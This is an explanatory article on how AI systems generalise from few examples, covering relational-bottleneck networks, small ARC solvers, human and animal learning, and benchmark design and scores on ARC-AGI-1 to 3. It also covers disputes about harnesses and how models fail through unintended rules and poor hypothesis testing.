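General text has much of the variety that these experiments supply artificially. The same sentence patterns recur with thousands of different names, and one name can be the giver in one story and the receiver in the next. Li and Webb cite work by Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022), who found that in-context learning depends on such features of the data, emerging when items came in bursts and when many items were rare. For example, a minor character's name may appear often for a few pages of a novel and then never again. Memorising facts about that character helps a model less than learning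 to look back through the page, because it can use that skill in every novel.

The variety of tasks matters as well as the variety of symbols. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to predict values from noisy examples of a linear rule, and varied the number of rules in the training data. With few rules, the network behaved like a Bayesian learner whose prior included only those rules, so its predictions on a new task blended the rules from training. Beyond a certain number of rules, it could solve new tasks almost as well as a method that assumes any linear rule is possible. The prompts contained the same kind of examples in both cases, so the difference came from the hypothesis space the network had learned in training.

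These are small networks on artificial tasks, and nobody can check whether the same holds for a frontier model by rerunning its pretraining with half the variety. Li and Webb suspect that the two stages missing from their networks need a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

### Building the comparison into the network

A designer can also supply the relation directly. A relational bottleneck is a part of a network that passes on how objects compare but not what they are. In one such design, CoRelNet, later layers receive only a table of similarities between objects. For the letters ABA, the table would show that the first and third match, and it would be identical for QRQ.

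Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, tested a version of this idea called SLOT-DWN. It works in three steps:

1. A pretrained vision module separates the picture into objects and gives each one a list of numbers, which the system converts to zeros and ones.
2. For every pair of objects, small lookup tables compare the two lists digit by digit. All pairs share the same tables, so what the network learns about one pair applies to every other.
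3. Further lookup tables combine the results into a score for each possible answer.

The networks trained on pictures of 5 of the 100 objects and had to apply the relations to the other 95. If the template bound applied, ρ would be only 2.5 for pairs of objects.

| Model | Same/different | Choose the pair with the same relation | Complete ABA, ABB or AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard image network | 66.6% | 49.9% | 54.8% |
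| Separate objects and a transformer | 68.5% | 74.0% | 78.3% |
| OCRA, separate objects and a bottleneck | 88.0% | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6% | 88.5% | 91.5% |

The model in the second row also receives separate objects but has no bottleneck, and on same/different it did hardly better than the image network. Picking out objects is therefore not enough when a model has only five to learn from.

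The vision module is pretrained, so these scores depend on more data than the five objects. The designers also knew that the tasks were about matching, and wired the network to compare corresponding digits. This wiring doesn't guarantee a comparison, because a table with two inputs can also learn to pass one of them on unchanged. But the bias was evidently strong enough for the network to learn the comparison from so few objects. It might help much less with relations such as "gave" or "is the mother of", which can't be detected by comparing two objects digit by digit.

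### Small models trained from scratch on ARC

The strongest evidence that systems can learn from little data comes from ARC. According to ARC Prize, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won its 2025 paper award, has about 7 million weights. TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, and improves both by repeatedly applying one small network. CompressARC, which took third place, has only 76,000 weights and trains on a single puzzle at a time, with no other data. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) improved on TRM using the same training puzzles.

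Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small transformer trained from random weights in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% for two dollars.

| System | Data before the test puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | About 20–34% | About 4% |
| TRM | ARC-style puzzles | About 45% | About 8% |
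| *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | ARC-style puzzles | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC-style puzzles, together with the test puzzles' examples | 44% | 7% |

None of these systems learned from general text, so many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can be solved without training on trillions of words, though the systems had other help.

The first kind is the choice of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues explain that the public training puzzles are meant to expose a solver to all the basic knowledge the test puzzles require, such as ideas about objects, counting and symmetry. Vakde's transformer learned from only about a thousand puzzles, but people had designed them to teach the right concepts. When Vakde trained a separate model on each test puzzle, the score dropped from 44% to 20%, so more than half of the original score depended on what the model carried over from other puzzles. The test answers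 stayed hidden throughout, so this was not cheating, but it is an easier setting than meeting one new puzzle at a time.

The second is altered copies of the puzzles. If black stays fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, and the eight flips and rotations raise the total to 2.9 million possible versions of one puzzle. Swapping colours raises diversity in much the same sense as ρ, because each of the nine colours can take every role. It works only because the designer knows that the swap leaves a puzzle valid. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* also used 100,000 passes through its training data, so it involved a lot of training even though the collection of puzzles was small.

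*arc tiny transformer models*, a set of models released in 2026, shows how scores rose with more training. A version with 50 million weights solved 0.75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after training on 100 million tokens and 9.0% after 3 billion. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each puzzle, it reached 47.75%.

The rest of the help came from the model's design. Vakde's model receives each cell's position as three coordinates, and its score fell to 24% when it instead received a single number for the cell's place in one long line. Removing the list of trained numbers that identifies each puzzle also lowered the score to 24%. TRM uses such lists too, and Vakde objects that its reported 7 million weights exclude more than 100 million in these lists. Storing so much about each puzzle makes a model closer to a lookup table than its advertised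 size suggests.

Training on earlier puzzles also makes later ones easier to learn. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) found that a pretrained TRM learned new puzzles much faster than one with random weights. The pretrained model had scored 10% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and reached 6.67% on unseen semi-private ones after fine-tuning within the contest's limits. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compared TRM with VARC, a small model that treats the grids as images. Training only at test time especially hurt TRM's performance, while VARC remained competitive. How much a small model needs pretraining therefore depends on its design.

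On ARC-AGI-2, all four systems in the table scored lower than AlexNot, Case and Danger's hand-built program search.

A later result is much harder to dismiss. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. The 2025 winner scored 24.03%, though on different puzzles. Faisal does not describe the training data. "From scratch" means that the model did not start from pretrained weights, but it could still have trained on millions of artificial puzzles, perhaps written by a much larger model. If the training set turns out to have been modest, this result would be the best evidence so far that good design can replace large-scale pretraining.

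On the same leaderboard, Frieder's system scored 87.22 with a pretrained model about 2,300 times as large. That model can also write programs, follow instructions and discuss the puzzle in English. A network trained only on grids has a prior for grids and would be useless for the invented word "bnik" or a Caesar cipher. Much of a general model's training data covers concepts that any one test won't involve.

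### How much data people need

People learn from far less text. By a common estimate, a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, so the training text for Llama 3 was more than 100,000 times as long. Words are only part of a child's experience. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old's brain has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the training text of a large language model. But much of what a child sees from one moment to the next is nearly the same, and by the reasoning behind ρ, these near-copies should add little.

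Infants provide a closer comparison with Li and Webb's networks, which failed to generalise after 200 prompts. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ti ga"). The infants then paid attention for longer to new syllables that broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than to new syllables that followed it ("wo fe wo"). However, the infants had been hearing speech for seven months, and they only had to notice a change, whereas the networks had to produce the missing word.

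Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite an experiment by Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik (2016), in which newly hatched ducklings imprinted on a pair of moving objects that were either alike or different. Given a choice of new pairs, the ducklings tended to follow the one with the same relation as the original pair. They had almost no experience and can't have learned this from thousands of examples, so their bias towards relations must be largely inborn.

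One could call evolution a very long period of pretraining, but the genome limits how much it can pass on. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which would fit into 750 megabytes, while the weights of Llama3-70B take up about 140 gigabytes in their usual format. Evolution's contribution to learning from a few examples must therefore be compact, and is probably more like a relational bottleneck than a store of learned rules.

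## How generalisation to new instances is tested

The ducklings had seen almost nothing before their test, so the experimenters could be sure that the new pairs of objects were new to them. Nobody can be that sure that a test item is new to a model trained on trillions of words. Test items can also differ from earlier examples in several ways, and a learner may handle one kind of difference but fail at another.

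### Four grades of novelty

| What is new | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the instance | Train on 600 of the 676 two-letter strings, test on the other 76 | The learner did more than memorise strings |
| The symbols | Train on strings of the letters A to W, test on XX and XY | The rule works for letters the learner has never handled |
| The combination | Teach "reverse the list" and "double every number" separately, then ask for both | The learner can apply one rule to the result of another |
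| The rule | Show three pairs of grids whose rule occurs in no earlier puzzle, then a fourth grid | The learner can work out a rule from its examples |

Passing a test at one grade does not guarantee passing tests at lower grades. ARC puzzles have new rules but always use the same ten colours, so a solver with a perfect score could still fail on a new symbol. Performance can also vary within a grade. Lake and Baroni's network combined "jump" with other words almost perfectly but failed on every command that required a longer output than those it was trained on.

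"New rule" is the hardest grade to define. A learner can't infer a rule outside its hypothesis space, so any new rule it finds must be made of operations it already has. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, every concept that the evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 require also occurs in the training puzzles. If so, ARC-AGI-1 tests new combinations of known concepts, and how new a rule is depends on how far its combination is from anything the learner has practised.

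The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), on the newest test in the ARC-AGI series, describes an attempt to measure how different two games are. Suppose that each game takes a 100-line program to solve. If a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common. This is a sensible use of program length, but the length of the shared program depends on the programming language, a weakness Goodman would have pointed out. Failing to find a short program also doesn't prove that none exists.

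### How a good score can mislead

A test might draw two-letter strings at random and ask whether the letters match. Only 26 of the 676 possible strings are "same", so a learner that always answers "different" will score about 96%. Using equal numbers of both kinds lowers its score to 50%. A learner can still score well on a short test by chance, since guessing on ten two-choice questions gets at least eight right about once in 18 attempts.

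Scores also rise when test items leak into the training data, which is usually called contamination. If a fifth of the items leaked and the learner gets all of those right but only 40% of the others, its score will be 52%. Removing exact copies from the training data is not enough, since a copy with the colours swapped helps the learner nearly as much. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data for either kind of copy.

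Human baselines are hard to interpret because "human performance" can mean the best person, the average person or anyone who succeeded. The baselines also depend on how hard people try. The 4.5% human error rate on Omniglot, for example, came from people who were not rewarded for accuracy and could probably have done better.

### Pictures, lists and formulas

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 picture puzzles in 1967. Each has six pictures on the left that fit a concept and six on the right that do not, and the solver must state the difference in words. A solver is very unlikely to guess the answer by luck, but someone has to judge whether a loosely worded answer is correct. Some later versions instead ask the solver to sort a new picture into the left or right group, which is easier to mark but gives a guesser a 50% chance of being right.

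Matrix puzzles, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices from 1938, show a grid of figures with the last one missing. For example, the number of dots might rise by one along each row while the shape stays the same. The solver usually picks the missing figure from six or eight options, and badly chosen wrong options can let the solver find the answer without using the grid. In RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated matrices from 2019, each wrong option differs from the right one in a single attribute. Suppose the options are a small black square, a large black square, a small white square and a small black circle. Most are small, most are black and most are squares, so the answer must be the small black square. Researchers later trained networks on the options alone, and the networks still did well on RAVEN.

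In list-function tests, the solver has to produce the output list, or a program that computes it, so it has no answer options to compare. These tests are also easy to extend, since a computer can generate as many new lists for a rule as needed.

In logical formula synthesis, a model has to state the concept itself in a form that a computer can check. In the INDUCTION benchmark (2026), this is a logical formula that fits small worlds of objects and relations. Suppose a world consists of a few people and the relation "is a parent of", and the marked people are those with grandchildren. The right formula is that *x* is a parent of some *y*, and *y* is a parent of some *z*. A long formula full of special cases could pick out the same people in the given worlds, but it would probably fail in a new family. ARC doesn't check the rule itself, because it scores only the output grid. A solver with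 the wrong rule can get a full score if its rule gives the same output as the right one on the query. For example, a half-turn and a left-right flip give the same result on any grid whose rows are identical.

### The hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC's puzzles have been hard to solve by guessing from the start. Even a three-by-three output grid has a billion possible colourings, and a solver gets two attempts. ARC guards against leaks mainly by keeping test puzzles secret. Testing a commercial model involves sending the semi-private puzzles to its developer's servers, so there is always a small risk that they leak. The fully private puzzles are safer because ARC Prize's rules forbid internet access during the contest's tests.

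People spend about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC Prize had more than 400 untrained people try the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | About 20% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
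| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 97.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 90.4% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's "Fields Model", contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

The o3 result was the turning point. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet recalled that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. The figures for Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) both report Chen's score, which the system achieved on an offline computer with puzzles it had never seen. In 2025 the best contest entry solved only a quarter of the puzzles in this format, but a year later scores were close to the maximum.

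Secret puzzles stop a model from memorising answers, but they don't stop it from practising on close relatives. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how that could happen:

1. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks its solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
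4. The loop repeats, perhaps for millions of puzzles, until hardly any private puzzle is far from one the model has practised.

ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the model grids of integers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

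That is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC. It is much weaker evidence for the loop, because the public puzzles and their colours have been on the web since 2019, and the model could have learned the code there. It also doesn't suggest that private answers leaked. Heavy practice would, however, make the private puzzles less novel. A puzzle that would present a new rule to a newcomer may be only a new instance of a familiar rule for a model that has solved a million similar puzzles.

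In 2024, Gary Marcus raised a related objection to o3, which OpenAI had trained on ARC's public training puzzles. He also denied that a high ARC score would amount to general intelligence. Chollet designed the training puzzles to teach the basic ideas, so training on them is less of a problem than it sounds. But it does mean that o3's score does not measure how well a model handles a format it has never seen.

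### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the example pairs with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come with no explanation of the controls or of what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by moving around.

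Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine the mechanics that earlier ones introduced. The games therefore test whether a player can find a new rule, then apply it to new instances, and then combine it with other rules.

The new games use no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, whereas only 25 of the new games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The semi-private and private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practice on the public set helps less.

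To screen out levels that could be solved by luck, the designers ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps. They wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed some lucky wins on tutorial levels.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, usually about ten per game, and considered a game only if at least two people finished it. With ten testers, a game that only one person in ten can solve would pass this check 26% of the time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the public games that range from ten successes in ten attempts to two in fourteen. Overall, players finished these games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

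### Counting actions

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the model takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first.

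The action count includes the actions a player takes to find out how the game works, so it penalises trial and error. In a 2025 trial contest on a few early games, the winning network learned which actions changed the picture and then explored widely. It scored 12.58%. Nothing that happens between actions is counted, so a model can reason for any length of time before it presses a key.

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which is more demanding than the median among everyone who tried. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which is consistent with the completion rate of 42%.

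ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and found that this gave too much weight to luck. It estimated that its scoring changes moved scores by about half a percentage point, but the models scored almost nothing at the time. The choice of baseline matters far more for a strong model. Suppose the second-best person took 20 actions on a level, the median person took 40 and the model took 30. The model scores 44% against the old baseline and the full 115% against the new one, the median.

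The limit of 115% also lets a model score 100% on a game without matching human efficiency on every level. In a game with five levels, a model that reaches the limit on the first four can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model in a test. It controls the model's input, its memory and the tools it can run. The scores below come from ARC Prize, except those for the three models released in late 2026, which Faisal reports.

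| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

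The dispute began with the 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to settle open problems in mathematics, and its developer found it odd that the model could hardly play simple puzzle games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company blamed two features of the standard harness:

- After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time.
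- Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 frames at most. Late levels can take a person 50 actions or more, which means that the model could forget the start of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI replaced both with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking from one action to the next, and compaction summarises a long record instead of deleting its beginning. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

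Chollet accepted the main point. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

ARC Prize still excludes harnesses built for these games from its official scores because of a test with Claude Opus 4.6. A harness that researchers had designed around three public games raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. Much of the skill evidently came from the designers. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 99% for a harness that makes the model write each game's rules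 as a program, but this is weak evidence of the model's own skill for the same reason. They used the easier public games, reran the weak results with another model or setting, and kept the higher score for each game.

The gap between the two official numbers became widely known with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored 99.9% at a lower reasoning setting, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. It still scored 96.7% with those features when reasoning was switched off.

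An odd result from ARC Prize supports OpenAI's diagnosis. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with reasoning set to "low". A likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. A little private reasoning may be worse than none because the model loses it after every move.

The standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal memory, while the other score shows what a model can do with the memory its customers get. The second score seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the players could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. The standard harness is also not quite neutral between models, because it puts those trained to rely on private reasoning at a disadvantage to those that tend to write everything down.

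Many reports in September made the mistake of comparing across the columns. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compares Sol with the standard harness to Astra with OpenAI's harness. With the standard harness for both, the jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Constantin's title overstates the case, though. In OpenAI's own test, Sol scored 38.3% even with retained reasoning and compaction, and on easier games than Astra played. Better memory can't explain the remaining gap to 99.9%, so most of that gap must be due to the model.

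### What a perfect score leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is a fair description. With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but now accepts that this was wrong. A model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person, or better.

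Astra's result is strong evidence about learning a new rule from little experience, because the semi-private games were secret and the designers had made them unlike the public ones. The best models had scored 0.5% on these games in March 2026. Developers may have trained later models on thousands of similar games, as ARC Prize suspects they did with the older puzzles, but nobody has published evidence that this happened with Astra.

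A system that needs few actions can still be expensive to run. The run behind the 96% figure cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Action efficiency is the right measure for learning from few examples because it measures how much a player has to see before it understands a game, but readers interested in expense need the cost per game.

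ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It said at the launch that a saturated benchmark would not prove this, and it stresses that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic mechanics. Marcus's objection to o3 applies here too, because a perfect score on one family of puzzles is only limited evidence of ability on other tasks.

These games are deterministic: the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a player needs to try it only once to learn the result. If one key press in ten misfired at random, a surprising result could mean either a misfire or a new rule, and the player would have to repeat actions to find out, losing points each time. The example pairs in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are also meant to be free of errors. A model can therefore score 100% on all three tests without having to judge whether an example is correct.

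The contest version of ARC-AGI-3 remains harder because teams must run open models on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won it in December 2026 with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. On the public leaderboard, Frieder's agents scored 75.56. The agents recorded confirmed and rejected rules in their own files, and Frieder did not train any weights on the test games.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to invent new ideas and not just apply known ones. Marking these tasks will be harder than marking a grid or counting key presses, because the designers may not know in advance what a good answer looks like.

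## Where generalisation from few examples fails

Noisy examples can mislead a model, but models also fail when every example is correct. Some of these failures don't lower a model's ARC score, which depends only on the output grid and not on the rule the model used to produce it.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state their rules as well as their answers. The 480 test cases came from ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy puzzles in ARC's format, each centred on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all current in mid-2025. They received each grid either as text, in a table with one digit for each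 colour, or as an image.

The researchers then read the rules and judged whether each one captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or failed to fit them.

In one puzzle, where digits represent colours, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead found the digits that occurred least often, sorted them and took the second smallest. Both rules would fit the example rows 1, 4, 7 and 2, 5, 9, because the middle digit of each row is also its second smallest. On the row 7, 1, 4, the intended rule would give 1 and Claude's would give 4. In the actual puzzle, Claude's rule happened to produce the correct output.

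The digits are only a code for colours, so their order and size mean nothing. But a model that reads digits can use both as features, which makes accidental shortcuts like this one more likely.

| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
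| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

These figures are for a medium reasoning budget with access to Python. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73% of the grids right, so o3 appears slightly better than people when it gets the puzzles as text. But o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule in at most 55% of cases. Its accuracy on text is therefore about 20 points too high as a measure of how well it grasps the concepts.

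When tasks are presented as images, accuracy understates how often a model recognises the concept. Gemini's accuracy was only 5.8%, but it stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often misjudged the size of a grid from its picture, and that error alone makes an answer wrong.

The comparison with people is less certain. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but the researchers could not classify another 19% because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those grids also came from unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also never saw the digits, and nobody has tested whether digits would lead them to the same shortcuts.

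In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the output grid followed from the model's stated rule, though the model might have used a different one. The rules varied between runs. Each model attempted a subset of 48 cases three times, and its rule got the same classification all three times in only about 55% of them.

Testing a rule on several inputs is another way to expose a bad one, without anyone having to judge English sentences. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three example pairs and ten queries. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual queries right, but every model solved all ten queries on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen had failed only when it didn't find the rule, it would have solved all ten on 63% of the puzzles.

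Part of that gap must come from rules that work on only some inputs, and part from mistakes in writing out a grid. Scoring answers only as correct or incorrect can't separate the two. Some of the most basic structural concepts were among the hardest. The best score on "same and different" puzzles was 44%, from Gemma 4 31B, while Qwen scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid.

These are medium-sized open models, and Beger and colleagues did not analyse the stated rules of any model newer than their original three. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is some indirect evidence about frontier models. Later levels of the benchmark's games build on earlier ones, so a rule that worked by accident on the first level would usually fail on the fourth. Astra therefore probably relied little on such rules, at least in those games.

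### Tests that cannot refute a guess

A learner that can choose its own examples could expose an unintended rule by trying a case where that rule should fail. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a secret rule, which was "any increasing sequence", and let them propose other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules.

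Every triple that fits the narrow guess also fits the wider rule, so testing one gets a "yes" whichever is correct and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Only a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow. If the guess is too wide, the useful triples are those that fit it. Looking for confirming cases is therefore a mistake only in some situations, including the one Wason set up.

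*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into 100 games played with words. A player might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier, all taken from the category "vertebrate", when the hidden rule is "animal". On each turn, the player states its hypothesis and proposes three more items, and a separate copy of the model playing the game answers whether they fit the rule. The player has 20 turns to find the rule.

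"Vertebrate" is a reasonable first guess. If "animal" covered four times as many words as "vertebrate", three examples drawn at random from the concept would favour "vertebrate" by 64 to 1 under the size principle. The game's examples are deliberately not random. The player can't know that, but it can test whether the concept includes invertebrates by trying a spider, a bee and a squid.

The 12 models differed greatly in how often they tested cases outside their current hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat made only 27% of its tests on cases that fit its hypothesis, and it won 75% of its games, the best result. The models without a separate reasoning stage mostly made 66% to 82% of their tests on cases that fit, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41% of its games. Reasoning did not help the smallest models; GPT-5-Nano won only 12%.

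In a statistical analysis of all 1,200 games, the estimated odds of winning were about 60 times lower for a player that made only confirming tests than for one that made none. Wrong replies from the second copy of the model had no clear effect. The researchers did not force any model to change its strategy, so the association may arise partly because better models both choose better tests and win more often for other reasons.

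Failed games often included guesses about spelling, such as "all the items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues link these guesses to failure, but a lost game always runs to the full 20 turns, which leaves more time for odd guesses. A player may also try spelling only after its better ideas have failed.

### What went wrong in the ARC-AGI-3 games

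An early guess can do more damage in a game because the player acts on it. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from a time when both models scored below 0.5%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen both the turning and the painting, but it never combined them into a plan.

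The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout. It then wasted actions testing Breakout rules that don't apply in ls20.

In other games, success on one level reinforced a wrong theory. Opus solved the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. That theory was good enough for the first level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept using a version of the theory and never recovered.

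The two models had opposite weaknesses. Opus tended to commit to a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several others but never acted on it. In ar25, a game about reflection, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A remedy for one model, such as telling Opus to consider more alternatives, could therefore make the other worse.

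ARC Prize gives examples of each failure but no counts, and it had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to get descriptions of the model's thinking. The standard harness may also have caused some of these failures, because a model that seemed unable to learn from a level may sometimes only have lost its private reasoning about that level.

### Rules that change without notice

A correct rule can also become wrong. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in October on hidden rules that change partway through a task. In a cybersecurity task, for example, the agent might see a list of measurements for each incident and choose one of four responses, from mild to drastic. Only some of the measurements matter. The agent can make up its own incidents and see how well each response would have worked.

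At some point, without warning, a different measurement replaces one of those that matter, and another starts to count in the opposite direction. The agent can discover this by testing again or by noticing that its responses have started to do badly. Random choices would score 0, and the best possible score is 100.

| Model | Score | Different cases tested, on average | Identifying what changed, out of 100 |
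|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

DeepSeek tested the most cases and retested the most old cases after the change, but it identified the change less well than Gemini did, so the amount of testing does not explain the ranking at the top.

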